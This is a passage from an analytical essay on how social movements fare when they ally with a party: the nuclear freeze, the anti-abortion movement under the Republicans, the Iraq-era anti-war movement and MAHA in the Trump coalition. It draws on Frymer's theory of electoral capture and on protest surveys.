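Some of the damage also came before Congress passed anything. Harold Willens, a businessman who paid for much of California's 1982 referendum campaign, expected local activists to follow decisions made in Los Angeles. The campaign spent about $2 million on advertising. According to Maar, one activist complained that it had failed to build networks that could send a congressman a hundred letters at short notice. Such networks would have been useful the following May, when members who had just voted for the freeze were deciding how to vote on the MX.

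A movement's alliance with a party can succeed, as it did in New Zealand. Activists there wanted to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports, and the Labour Party adopted their demand and won the 1984 election. The new prime minister, David Lange, tried to soften the policy and looked for an American ship that could visit without much protest. A peace group anticipated this and published a list of every American ship able to carry nuclear weapons. Lange's cabinet then refused to admit the ship he had chosen. Meyer thinks the movement was by then strong enough to punish Labour for breaking its promise. The demand also suited an alliance with a party, since the government could carry it out alone and anyone could check whether a ship had docked. However, New Zealand was far from any likely nuclear war and gave up little by imposing the ban.

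### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

Meyer and Wittner both argue that the American movement influenced Reagan even though it never achieved a freeze. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In January 1984 he announced that he meant to resume arms talks with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not come to power until March 1985, so he cannot have caused this change in Reagan's position.

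Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner in 1999 that the administration had seen the freeze as a danger to its weapons programme in Congress and to Reagan's re-election. Memories of motives are often unreliable after so long, but the memos from 1982 support his account. They show that the White House took the movement seriously, though it might have written the same memos if it had only wanted to change its image.

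According to Secretary of State George Shultz, Reagan said in the autumn of 1983 that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. In that remark, Reagan himself connected a change of policy with public pressure.

Other historians, including Paul Lettow, give the credit to Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar replies that Reagan left nuclear policy to officials who detested arms control, so something else must have forced them to reconsider. Shultz's story somewhat weakens this reply, because Reagan persisted with his idea even though it horrified his officials. The most likely explanation is that Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons and the movement gave him a political reason to act on it.

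The case for the American freeze movement's influence is weaker for the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The idea, known as the zero option, came from the West German peace movement. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt took it up, and the Reagan administration proposed it in late 1981, after its officials had convinced themselves that the Soviets would refuse. The American movement was still fairly small then. Gorbachev later accepted the offer, and Reagan could hardly reject his own proposal. The American movement may still have helped by making it politically harder for Reagan to abandon arms control.

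Wittner goes further and says the freeze campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, when both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. He notes that Gorbachev credited antiwar organisations with shaping his thinking. But Gorbachev had reasons to flatter Western activists, and by the early 1990s the Soviet Union was collapsing, which would have slowed its weapons programme even without the campaign.

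The alliance with the Democrats probably helped put pressure on Reagan. McFarlane called the freeze a "serious partisan political threat", and it could be that only because the Democrats might use it. This is the best argument for the alliance, but it applies mainly to 1982 and 1983. Once Reagan had softened his language and promised talks, Mondale had much less to attack. By then the movement had already committed itself to helping the Democrats win.

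## The anti-abortion movement in the Republican Party

By 1984 committed freeze supporters were in a position similar to what Paul Frymer calls electoral capture. He developed the idea to explain how American parties have treated Black voters, and the anti-abortion movement is a good test of whether it applies more widely. Abortion opponents vote overwhelmingly Republican, as a captured group would. Yet in 2022 the Supreme Court gave them the ruling they had wanted for almost fifty years. Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization overturned Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision that had established a constitutional right to abortion.

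### Frymer's theory of electoral capture

Frymer argues in *Uneasy Alliances* that a party may do better by ignoring a group if courting it would drive away more voters than it brought in. He disputes the common scholarly argument that competition between two parties helps neglected groups because at least one party will seek their votes.

On this account, a party can take a group for granted when the group votes almost wholly for it, the rival party doesn't compete for the group's votes, and courting the group would lose the party swing voters, who might vote for either side. Loyalty alone doesn't make a group captured, since a group may stay because the party represents it well rather than because the rival doesn't want it. A captured group's members can still abstain or start a third party, but Frymer considers a third party usually "electorally suicidal".

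His opening example is Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. Democratic leaders believed the party's association with civil rights had cost it white voters. For the first time in almost three decades, their platform did not mention redressing racial injustice. Clinton promised welfare reform and accused an obscure rapper, Sister Souljah, of advocating violence against white people. White voters approved of his remarks by three to one, and Black voters disapproved by nearly the same margin. Many Black Democrats were unhappy with the campaign, but the Republicans were not competing for their votes, and Clinton won.

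Frymer thinks the problem is much older than Clinton. In the 1820s northern and southern politicians founded the Democratic Party partly to keep slavery out of national politics, so they could win elections together. The rival Whigs then did much the same. In Frymer's view, national parties have mostly competed for white voters ever since, and their leaders have played down Black voters' demands to win white support.

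### A worked example

Suppose a group casts 10 per cent of all votes and gives nine-tenths of them to one party, adding 9 percentage points to its total. The group asks for a law. If the party agreed, it would gain 0.5 points from members who would otherwise stay at home, but 1.5 points of swing voters would move to the rival. Each switch takes a vote from the party and gives one to the rival, so the switches would reduce the party's margin by 3 points. Overall, its margin would fall by 2.5 points, so the party refuses.

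The answer may change if some members would punish a refusal. Suppose a fifth of the group's party voters, or 1.8 points, are angry enough to do so.

| What the angry voters do if the party refuses | Cost of refusing | Cost of agreeing | The party's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for it anyway | 0 | 2.5 points | Refuse |
| Stay at home | 1.8 points | 2.5 points | Refuse |
| Vote for the rival | 3.6 points | 2.5 points | Agree |

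With these numbers, the party would do better to agree once about 14 per cent of the group's party voters were ready to switch to the other party. If those voters would stay at home instead of switching, the threshold would be about 28 per cent.

The share of swing voters who object also matters. If the law drove away only 0.2 points of them, the party would lose 0.4 points and gain 0.5, so it would agree even if every member of the group were certain to vote for it. A group that can't threaten to leave can therefore still get what it wants if other voters don't notice or don't mind.

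### From the Hyde Amendment to Dobbs

Abortion opponents won their most important federal law before they aligned with either party. In 1976 a Congress with Democratic majorities passed the Hyde Amendment, with support from both parties. The amendment stops federal health programmes from paying for most abortions. Congress has renewed it every year since, and has extended similar bans to soldiers, federal prisoners and Peace Corps volunteers, according to The Nation (2026). The magazine, which is on the left, reports that by 2010 the amendment had caused more than a million people who could not afford an abortion to give birth.

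The anti-abortion movement began to join the Republican coalition in the late 1970s, as part of the Christian right. The political scientist Daniel Schlozman told Engler and Engler, for *How to Take Over a Political Party*, that the movement had to accept second place behind economic conservatives for a long time. Congress passed few significant anti-abortion laws after that alliance began, and the best known, the Partial-Birth Abortion Ban Act of 2003, banned only one method. This is weak evidence that the party neglected the movement, because Congress could not have banned abortion while Roe stood.

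Because of Roe, the movement's main demand became the appointment of judges who would overturn it. This took decades, partly because a president has no control over a judge once the Senate has confirmed one. In 1992 five justices, all appointed by Republican presidents, voted to keep the core of Roe. Donald Trump appointed three justices in his first term, and all three voted to overturn Roe.

Frymer counted the Christian right among the groups that had recently become captured. He was writing in the 1990s, when Roe was still in force despite years of Republican presidents. The later success of the judicial strategy doesn't refute him, but it shows that a captured group can win when its party can meet its demand at little political risk. Promises about judges probably carried little risk. Abortion opponents understood these promises and turned out to vote because of them, while swing voters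 who wanted abortion to stay legal could ignore them because it was still legal. Republican legislators could also vote for bans without much risk, since the courts would block the bans.

Dobbs let the states make their own abortion laws. By July 2026, 13 states had banned abortion with exceptions for the life of the mother, and another 10 had limits at various stages of pregnancy, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pro-life movement is in jeopardy. Can it pull through?* (2026). In the other 27, abortion was legal at least until the fetus could survive outside the womb.

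### The 2024 retreat

After Dobbs, a vote for a ban could produce one, so swing voters had a reason to care. Voters have decided 22 ballot measures on abortion since the ruling, and supporters of abortion rights have won 60 per cent of the total vote, according to Mother Jones' *Battered by the midterms, abortion foes turn the screws on the GOP* (2026). How much the issue has hurt Republican candidates is less clear. Republican governors in Florida, Georgia, Iowa and Ohio who had signed abortion restrictions all won re-election in 2022, and activists can cite those wins to argue that the party lost elsewhere because its candidates had nothing to say. In the Washington Examiner's *Republicans settle into post-Dobbs reality for 2026 election*, a spokesman for the anti-abortion group Live Action called the party's response to the ruling flat-footed and inarticulate.

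Trump blamed abortion for the party's poor results in 2022. During his 2024 campaign he ruled out a federal ban and had the Republican platform's long-standing language on abortion rewritten to leave the issue to the states, as LifeSiteNews' *Republican weakening on abortion could destroy midterm enthusiasm, poll warns* (2026) recounts. Marjorie Dannenfelser, who runs Susan B. Anthony Pro-Life America, one of the movement's leading election groups, called him as soon as he announced his position. She recalled in Mint's *The antiabortion movement is turning on Trump* that he said "It's killing us" and told her a hard line was losing Republicans votes.

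The movement was badly placed to object because its members had meant different things by overturning Roe. Some wanted to return the question to the states, and Trump could say he had done this. Others saw overturning Roe as the first step towards a national ban. Members did not need to settle this difference while Roe stood, so the demand worked much like the ambiguous word at the centre of a conflationary alliance. Dannenfelser now describes leaving abortion to the states as the other side's position.

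The exit polls from that November fit Frymer's conditions closely. Trump won 92 per cent of voters who wanted abortion illegal in most cases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump and the pro-life movement's 'problem'*. Voters who wanted it illegal in all cases had the most reason to resent his retreat, but 88 per cent of them still voted for him. He tied with Kamala Harris, at 49 per cent each, among those who wanted it legal in most cases. The polls can't show how many of that last group he would have lost by promising a national ban. But he kept nearly all of the movement's voters without promising one, and the Democrats, who wanted to restore the protections of Roe, were not trying to win them.

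### The dispute over abortion pills

Most of the movement's quarrels with the second Trump administration have been about mifepristone, one of the two drugs doctors normally prescribe for an abortion by pill. In 2023, under President Biden, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally allowed patients to get it by mail after an online consultation. A clinic in New York can now send pills to a woman in Mississippi, where abortion is illegal. About a quarter of American abortions happen through telemedicine, according to NHPR's *The Supreme Court keeps abortion pill mifepristone available by telehealth* (2026), and this is a large part of why the total has risen since Dobbs. The Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights, counted more than 1.1 million abortions provided by clinicians in 2025, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds mail access to abortion pill mifepristone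 for now*.

The movement wanted the FDA to restore the requirement that patients see a doctor in person to get mifepristone, which the agency could do without a vote in Congress. In May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, promised a complete review of the drug's risks. That autumn the FDA approved another generic version. Officials said the law gave them no choice, although Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told The Wall Street Journal that they could have delayed the approval.

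Relations got worse over the winter. In December, Dannenfelser's group called on Trump to fire Makary after a news report that Makary was delaying the safety review, and the White House refused. Trump then told House Republicans to be "flexible" about the Hyde Amendment in negotiations over health subsidies, as The Dialog's *Failure to act on abortion priorities risks GOP voter enthusiasm* reported. Dannenfelser phoned him again and reached his voicemail.

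The administration also opposed Republican states in court. Louisiana had sued the FDA to stop the pills being sent by mail, and the Justice Department asked judges to pause or dismiss this and similar cases. On May 1, 2026, an appeals court sided with Louisiana and blocked mailing of the pills nationwide. The Supreme Court suspended that order two weeks later, so the pills can still be mailed while the case continues. The FDA, the defendant, filed no brief with the Supreme Court on either side. Samuel Alito, who wrote the Dobbs opinion, dissented and called the mailing of the pills "a scheme to undermine our decision in Dobbs". In September the appeals court's judges questioned whether Louisiana had the right to sue, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*.

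Activists suspected that the administration was waiting until after the midterm elections to act. According to Mother Jones, White House officials told the Justice Department to put off any major action that might cause a backlash, and assured abortion opponents that after the vote "the gloves will be off". The White House and the FDA deny having delayed the safety review of the abortion pill for political reasons. Makary said he needed a new system for monitoring drug safety, though some of his staff disputed this. In October the FDA announced that the review would continue into 2027, according to ABC News' *FDA says its review of abortion pill will continue into next year* (2026).

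Whatever the reason for the delay, the review helped the White House in much the same way that the freeze resolution had helped members of Congress who also voted for the MX missile. The White House spokeswoman could point to the review when journalists asked about the movement's complaints, while the pills continued to arrive by mail.

### The threat to stay at home

Few abortion opponents would vote for a Democrat, so the movement's leaders threatened to withhold campaign help. In a column quoted by the Colorado Times Recorder (2026), Dannenfelser warned Republicans before the March for Life in January 2026 that if they ignored their base they could expect "No passionate door-knockers. No literature. No endorsements". In February her group released a poll in which 32 per cent of Republican primary voters said they would be less enthusiastic about voting if the party's leaders abandoned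 anti-abortion policies. The group had paid for the poll, and people who feel less enthusiastic often vote anyway.

SBA Pro-Life America didn't carry out the threat. It had already announced that it would spend $80 million on the midterms and make 4.5 million home visits, according to The Christian Post's *SBA Pro-Life America to spend $80M on midterm elections battle* (2025). By November its canvassers had reached nearly 4 million voters at their doors. Dannenfelser had a sensible reason to send them, since a Democratic victory would put people in office who wanted to protect abortion in federal law and abolish the Hyde Amendment. Republican strategists could see this too, so they had little reason to believe the threat.

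The Republicans still lost heavily, and the Democrats will take over the Senate in January 2027. Dannenfelser blamed low turnout among abortion opponents. She told Rosentreter, in *Abandoning pro-life voters helped cause GOP midterm losses, pro-life org says*, that her canvassers had found "almost zero pre-existing enthusiasm" for Republican candidates. Election analysts mostly blamed the cost of living and the conflict in Iran, which had raised petrol prices. Some abortion opponents may well have stayed home, but the evidence comes from a group that wants the party to think so, and unhappy Republicans had plenty of other reasons not to vote.

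The group has exaggerated its voters' importance before. It claims that Trump would have lost in 2024 if 1 or 2 per cent of anti-abortion voters had stayed at home. Suppose these voters cast a third of all ballots and, as the group says, 91 per cent of them chose Trump. If 2 per cent had stayed at home, his vote would have fallen by about 0.6 points, less than his margin in Wisconsin, the closest state he carried.

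If many abortion opponents did abstain in 2026, they hurt their own cause along with the party. In Texas, which has some of the strictest abortion laws, Democrats swept the statewide offices, and the incoming attorney general announced the next day that he would stop suing out-of-state suppliers of abortion pills. Abstaining would have helped elect people who intend to repeal abortion restrictions, without earning the gratitude that voters who switch parties might get from the candidates they help elect.

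### The fight over the FDA nominee

The movement had more leverage in the Senate. Trump had nominated Heidi Overton, a White House adviser, to run the FDA. She had written in 2023 that mifepristone was "dangerous to women". Republicans outnumbered Democrats 12 to 11 on the committee considering her, so a single Republican could block her if every Democrat voted no. On November 11, Dannenfelser's group urged senators to delay the nomination until the administration promised to restore in-person dispensing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anti-Abortion Group Urges Senate To Delay Trump's FDA Pick*.

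The White House withdrew the nomination six days later, saying that Overton lacked the votes. But Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the committee, said that she would have passed, and that the administration gave her up to avoid making commitments that senators opposed to abortion had asked for. But *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that senators also doubted she would stand up to Trump on vaccines, and that Cassidy himself had called her views on vaccines "almost disqualifying".

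If Cassidy is right, Republicans believed the movement's threat, but the White House still thought making the concession would be worse than losing the nominee. The movement also lost an FDA commissioner who shared many of its views. *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA* (Detrow and Lupkin, 2026) reports that Cassidy doubts the present Senate will have time to confirm anyone else. The next Senate will have a Democratic majority.

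### Whether the party paid its debt

One reading of this history is that the movement's loyalty to the Republicans worked. The movement asked the party for judges who would overturn Roe and, after a long wait, got them. Political Wire's *Anti Abortion Activists Grow Angry With Trump* (2026) quotes Politico's judgement that supporting Trump brought the movement "major dividends" in his first term. If the movement had alternated between the parties, it might never have got presidents to choose judges with Roe in mind. Schlozman, speaking before Dobbs, attributed the threat to Roe to a project that the whole party had pursued over many years. On this view, a national ban is a new demand that the party was never obliged to meet.

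But the words "in full" are hard to defend. The movement wanted fewer abortions, and there are now more. Its complaint about the pills is also more than a new demand, because a federal rule that the administration has left in place makes it much easier to evade the state bans the movement won through Dobbs. Even someone who thinks each state should decide for itself could object to that rule.

The other reading is that the party dropped the movement once it became a political liability. This reading fits the years since 2022 much better. Trump rewrote the platform, his administration left the postal rule alone, and he was willing to bargain over the Hyde Amendment. In October 2026, several Republican candidates for governor were also softening their positions, according to PBS News' *The Republican governor candidates walking back some of their abortion stances* (2026). But this reading does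 not easily explain why Republicans had earlier kept working for a ruling that many of their voters had nearly given up on.

The party may have weighed the movement's demands against swing votes in the same way throughout. Before 2022 it could satisfy abortion opponents with judges and lose few swing voters, but meeting the demands that remained afterwards would have lost it many more. The movement was no more able to leave the party in 2018 than in 2026, so its dependence cannot by itself explain why it won in one period and lost in the other. Its dependence does explain why it could do so little once its demands put more votes at risk. Some of the movement's trouble is unrelated to the alliance, because most voters oppose its remaining aims and a party that wants to win elections would resist them however skilfully the movement bargained.

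The movement may have more leverage in the 2028 Republican presidential primary. Dannenfelser's group plans to spend a total of $160 million on the midterms and that primary, and it wants candidates to commit to national action before it helps them. An abortion opponent can switch from one Republican to another in a primary without helping a Democrat, much as the Anti-Saloon League's voters could when the League looked for a dry challenger. The winner would then have to defend the commitment to the general electorate. A real choice between the parties seems more distant for abortion opponents. *Major right-wing group blasts GOP over 'hundreds of thousands of dead babies'* (Luthra and Panetta, 2026) reports that the midterms brought in more Democrats who call themselves personally "pro-life". The party's leaders still want a federal law protecting abortion rights, however.

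## The anti-war movement and the Democratic Party, 2003–2010

The American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan grew very large under President George W. Bush, a Republican. It collapsed after the Democrats won Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008, although both wars continued. Most anti-war activists stopped taking part, unlike abortion opponents, who kept campaigning for a party that had become less supportive of them.

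At least six anti-war demonstrations drew more than 100,000 people between 2001 and 2006, according to *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*, Reason's review of *Party in the Street* (2015). That book, by the political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas, is the main study of the movement's collapse. It argues that Democratic victories and dislike of Bush had more to do with the collapse than any change in foreign policy.

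### How the surveys worked

Heaney and Rojas took teams to most of the largest national protests from 2004 to 2010 and surveyed more than 10,000 people. Each surveyor picked one person as an "anchor", counted along to the fifth person and gave that person a questionnaire. This stopped surveyors from choosing whoever looked friendliest. Few people refused. According to *Selection and response bias* (Walgrave and Verhulst, 2011), the first round covered events in seven cities in 2004 and 2005 and had 2,529 respondents, with a response rate of 89 per cent.

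The best evidence on the collapse comes from *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), in which Heaney and Rojas analysed 5,398 surveys from 27 protests held between January 2007 and December 2009. The questionnaire asked about party, membership of organisations, past activism and reasons for coming, according to a University of Michigan press release, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). The two researchers also interviewed 40 movement leaders and watched activists at planning meetings, vigils and lobbying days.

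### The change in the crowds

The largest of the 27 protests drew more than 100,000 people, by the researchers' count, to Washington on January 27, 2007, less than three months after the Democrats won Congress. By October 2009 protests were drawing hundreds. Over the whole period the share of protesters who called themselves Democrats fell from about 50 per cent to roughly 20, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Econlib (2011). United for Peace and Justice, the coalition behind the 2007 march, once had paid staff and a budget of more than $1 million. By 2010 it had volunteers, no headquarters and less than $100,000.

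In the press release's figures for 2009, Democrats fell from 37 per cent of protesters in January to 19 per cent in November, while members of third parties rose from 16 to 34 per cent. But each month's figures come from only one event, a protest at Barack Obama's inauguration in January and a rally by the Black Is Back Coalition in November. The rally probably attracted a different crowd from a general peace march. The fall in the Democrats' share since 2007 is better evidence because it is based on many more events.

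The departure of Democrats can't by itself explain why the crowds shrank. If half of 100,000 marchers were Democrats and all of them stopped coming, 50,000 people would remain. Suppose a typical protest in October 2009 had 500 people, a fifth of them Democrats. Then one in 500 Democrats remained (100 of 50,000), compared with one in 125 of the others (400 of 50,000). These numbers are only an illustration, because they compare a national march with much smaller events, but they suggest that Democrats left at a higher rate and that nearly everyone else left too.

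Heaney and Rojas argue that the Democrats' withdrawal broke up the movement's broadest coalition and left smaller, more radical groups acting alone, so the movement could no longer reach critical mass. This is plausible, since people are less likely to travel to a march they expect to be small, but it is harder to test with a survey of the people who came.

### Why Democrats went home

Many activists belonged to both the party and the movement. Under Bush they didn't have to choose between them, because protesting against the war also meant protesting against a Republican president. Organisers encouraged this overlap. For a protest outside the 2004 Republican convention, United for Peace and Justice used the slogan "The World Says No to the Bush Agenda". In the surveys, Democrats with stronger anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend anti-war rallies.

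Once Democrats held power, protesting against the wars meant protesting against Democrats. In *Social Movements in a Polarized America* (2015), the last chapter of their book, Heaney and Rojas argue that party identities tended to be stronger and more lasting than movement identities, so the party's interests prevailed. Most of the activists who left the movement still disliked the wars, but they trusted Obama to deal with them, and many turned to health care reform. MoveOn, a progressive membership group that had been one of the movement's leading organisations, kept its anti-war positions but also put its effort into health care.

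The anti-war movement faded when its ally won an election, as large numbers of people separately decided to spend their time on something else. No party leader had to strike a deal with the movement or betray it. Demobilisation after an ally's victory differs from capture, in which members keep working for an ally that ignores them. It also destroys the movement's threat to withdraw its support, because the people who would have carried it out are no longer active. The freeze campaign, by contrast, faded when its ally lost an election.

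### War policy under Bush and Obama

Heaney and Rojas find more continuity than change between Bush's and Obama's war policies. The economist Bryan Caplan reprints much of their account in *Party in the Street and the Party in Their Heads*, a post on his blog Bet On It. In November 2008, after Obama's election, the Bush administration signed an agreement to withdraw American forces from Iraq by the end of 2011. Obama had campaigned on withdrawing them within sixteen months, which would have been twenty months sooner, but in office he largely followed Bush's timetable. His officials also discussed keeping about 15,000 troops in Iraq after 2011, and the last troops left on schedule only because Iraq would not exempt them from its courts.

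Obama escalated the war in Afghanistan. During the campaign he had proposed sending two or three more brigades, at most about 15,000 troops. In 2009 he ordered a far larger build-up, and the American force grew from roughly 35,000 when he took office to 100,000 by August 2010. In his first four years, 1,530 American service members died there, compared with 630 in all eight years under Bush. Heaney and Rojas conclude that Obama was at best slightly more peaceful than another Republican president would have been, and at worst somewhat more warlike.

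This is a little unfair to the people who had marched mainly against the Iraq war. By the time Obama took office, a signed agreement had set an end date for that war, so they had some reason to think they had won. Obama had also told voters he would send more troops to Afghanistan, though not how many.

### Other explanations for the collapse

Heaney and Rojas concede that activists burned out after years of protest and that money became scarce after the financial crisis of 2008–2009. But they reply that the decline was disproportionately among Democrats. A cause that affected everyone equally would not have produced this difference.

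Protests were already shrinking in 2007 and early 2008, so the financial crisis cannot have started the decline. The crisis may have forced struggling organisations that depended on donations to close, and it gave Democrats another urgent concern.

War fatigue is harder to rule out. People with weaker ties to a cause tend to leave it first, whichever party they support, so fatigue could look like party loyalty if Democrats had been less committed to protest from the start. Surveys from 2007 to 2010 suggest that they were. Democrats were less likely than other demonstrators to have attended an earlier anti-war protest or a training session.

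The planned withdrawal from Iraq can't explain why the movement lost people in 2007, when Bush was sending more troops there. It fits 2009 better, although it doesn't explain why the escalation in Afghanistan failed to bring people back. This explanation is hard to separate from party loyalty using the surveys, because a Democrat who stopped protesting because the Iraq war was ending and another who stopped because Obama was president might both say that Obama was handling the war well. Heaney and Rojas would count some of the withdrawal's effect as party loyalty anyway, since they think party loyalty shaped how activists interpreted ambiguous policies.

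The surveys also covered only people who came to a protest, so they don't show why others had stopped coming. Some of the change may also have come from protesters changing their party label. During 2009 the Democrats' share fell by 18 percentage points and the third parties' share rose by 18, and a few of the new third-party members may have been Democrats who were angry with Obama. Changes of label would not explain why the crowds shrank.

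People also disagree about whether the members or their leaders gave up first. David Swanson, an anti-war organiser, argues in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship* that the big drop came in 2007, as Democrats became more interested in electing a president than in opposing wars. That March the House voted on a war-funding bill backed by its Democratic speaker, Nancy Pelosi. Representative Barbara Lee wanted to fund only a withdrawal. MoveOn polled its members on Pelosi's bill without mentioning Lee's plan, and by Swanson's account one of its leaders admitted leaving the plan out because members would have preferred it. If so, MoveOn's leaders steered the result, and the poll helped to hide this by looking democratic.

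Heaney and Rojas found that the major organisations, if anything, tried harder to mobilise people in 2007 and 2008, while individual activists became less interested. They think leaders' decisions mattered more in 2009 and 2010. Their evidence on this is broader than Swanson's, which concerns a few groups he was quarrelling with at the time. Party loyalty probably explains much of why Democrats left the movement faster than others, but the surveys can't show what share of the whole collapse it caused.

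### Whether more distance would have helped

Heaney and Rojas think that working with the Democratic Party was "still most likely the best strategy available" to the anti-war movement, as Reason quotes them. They compare the movement with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against economic inequality, whose activists rebuffed MoveOn and shouted down a Green Party candidate. Occupy avoided being co-opted, but its hostility to parties drastically narrowed its support.

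The Tea Party was a conservative movement that became a wing of the Republican Party. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement* judges it the most successful of three movements, and it was also the closest to a party. But the Tea Party wanted lower taxes on the rich, and rich donors funded its work, so its success may owe as much to money as to its closeness to the Republicans.

Heaney and Rojas think the anti-war movement could have run more primary challenges against pro-war Democrats and raised money from people who were not Democratic donors. They also suggest teaching supporters that activism must continue after their party wins. Reason's reviewer doubts that any of this would have made loyalty to the movement stronger than loyalty to the party.

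Party loyalty has not always led people to leave an anti-war movement. In the 1960s, protesters marched against Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat. Opinion on the Vietnam War was much less partisan than opinion on Iraq, and the draft gave young men a personal reason to protest. Politics Outdoors' *Where's the peace movement?* (2012) points out that an all-volunteer army exposed only a small part of the public to danger, so most Americans could ignore the war.

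### Piven on movements and elections

In an interview with Engler (2021), *Frances Fox Piven Wants You to Raise Hell*, the political scientist Frances Fox Piven argues that movements win by dividing the groups that parties must unite to win. In a two-party system politicians need a majority, so they look for issues and language that bring different groups together. In what Piven calls "dissensus politics", activists raise issues that force people to take sides, and they accept that they will drive some away. Her example is a wave of rent strikes, which would set tenants against landlords and then divide everyone who sympathised with either side. Politicians with both kinds of supporter might offer a housing bill to keep their coalition from splitting.

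She applied the idea to Obama just after his election. In *Obama Needs a Protest Movement*, published in The Nation, she wrote that he would calculate "whom he has to conciliate and whom he can ignore". Her example was Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933 with no plans for a pro-union law but signed one in 1935, when mass strikes were threatening the economic recovery and his majority.

By Piven's reasoning, the anti-war movement went quiet when it had the most to gain from disruption. Obama had won with the votes of people who opposed the Iraq war, and large marches against the Afghan build-up might have made him fear losing some of them. But many potential marchers wanted his coalition to hold together because they also wanted health care reform. Piven's method works only if activists are willing to damage a party they may still vote for.

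Piven also says that winning is always good for movements, because election promises raise people's hopes and encourage them to act. The anti-war movement is a strong counterexample. The 1930s may have been different because strikers still had low wages after Roosevelt won, and could tell from their own lives whether he had helped them. Most anti-war marchers had to judge Obama's wars from the news, which made it easier to trust him.

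Daniel Schlozman, who explained the Christian right's long wait for the end of Roe, takes nearly the opposite view. In Commons Library's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?*, he argues that no movement can keep up mass protest for decades, so a movement should become a lasting part of a party and supply it with votes, money and networks. The party then has a reason to keep paying attention to the movement after the protests end, though the movement must give up some freedom to criticise its allies. He says activists against the Vietnam War later rose high in the Democratic Party but brought no organised movement with them to oppose later wars.

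According to ZNetwork, 81 members of the House signed a letter in 2007 promising not to fund more war, and almost all of them then voted to fund it.

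## Make America Healthy Again in the Trump coalition, 2024–2026

Make America Healthy Again, or MAHA, is an American movement whose members want fewer additives in food and fewer pesticides on farms, and many also distrust vaccines. It joined Donald Trump's coalition in August 2024, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ended his independent presidential campaign and endorsed Trump. Trump won and made Kennedy his health secretary, so MAHA had its own leader in the cabinet, which the anti-war movement never had under Obama. In February 2026 Trump signed an order to protect supplies of the weedkiller glyphosate. Kennedy defended the order, although he had sued a maker of glyphosate when he was an environmental lawyer.

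### The bargain of August 2024

Kennedy had voters to offer Trump. Brehm and Motta (2026) report in *MAHA suffered heavy losses in the 2026 midterms* that his campaign had reached 15 per cent support in July 2024. Trump wanted to defeat Kamala Harris, and Kennedy wanted to pursue policies on food, farming and vaccines that earlier Republicans would have rejected. Hooper and Gardner, in *MAHA at a post-midterms crossroads*, call this a relationship of convenience.

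Some activists knew they were unlikely to get what they wanted from Trump. In Michigan Public's *A fight over weed killer is exposing cracks in the MAHA-GOP alliance* (2026), Kelly Ryerson, who has campaigned against glyphosate for more than a decade, described her support for him as a gamble. She had hoped he was irreverent enough to defy the chemical companies. Jerold Mande, a former official who served presidents of both parties, pointed out that governments change policy mainly through funding and regulation, and that Republicans have usually avoided both. Peter Lurie, who runs a health advocacy group, told Mosbergen (2026), in *MAHA Supporters Say Trump’s Broken Promises Helped Democrats Win*, that it had never made sense to expect a pro-business administration to restrict dangerous chemicals.

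But Kennedy had few better options. An independent with 15 per cent of the vote would have won no power, and the Democrats would not have let him rewrite vaccine policy.

The movement's supporters wanted different things. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found in April that 41 per cent of American adults supported MAHA. Two-thirds of these supporters were Republicans or leaned Republican, and 21 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Asked for their main reason for supporting it, 19 per cent said they wanted people to be healthier, 15 per cent mentioned harmful substances in food, and 4 per cent mentioned vaccines or medical choice. One New Yorker answered that health care should be a right. The movement's name worked much like the shared word in a conflationary alliance, so the administration could please some supporters while ignoring what others had joined for.

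### What the movement won and lost

Kennedy's allies got several senior health posts, and he headed a presidential commission on MAHA's concerns. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture deals with farmers. *The MAHA movement is mad about the weedkiller glyphosate and Trump's EPA* (Stone, 2026) reports Ryerson's complaint that people from the chemical industry had taken key posts at the EPA.

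| Area | What the movement won | What it lost or did not get | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | Kennedy as health secretary, and allies at the head of the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration | Chemical-industry people in key EPA posts | Brehm and Motta; Stone |
| Food | New dietary guidelines and some action on food dyes | Enough work on ultra-processed food to satisfy one of Kennedy's top aides | Michigan Public; Mosbergen |
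| Vaccines | Changes to the childhood vaccine schedule | Withdrawal of the COVID vaccine | KFF; Mosbergen |
| Pesticides | Removal of a liability shield from the House farm bill | The glyphosate order, the government's support for Bayer in court, and approval of five ingredients that environmental groups class as "forever chemicals" | Mosbergen; Michigan Public |

Activists and ordinary supporters judged this record differently. Mosbergen reports that a group of activists published a scorecard of 42 promises, which counted none as kept, 5 as partly kept and 37 as broken. Yet in KFF's April poll, 72 per cent of MAHA voters approved of the administration's handling of food policy and 67 per cent of its handling of vaccines, though only about a third approved strongly.

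Many doctors and scientists have criticised Kennedy's cuts to vaccine recommendations, so what the movement counts as a win may harm public health. The case is relevant to entanglement because the coalition gave the movement much of what it wanted on vaccines and very little on pesticides.

### The pesticide dispute

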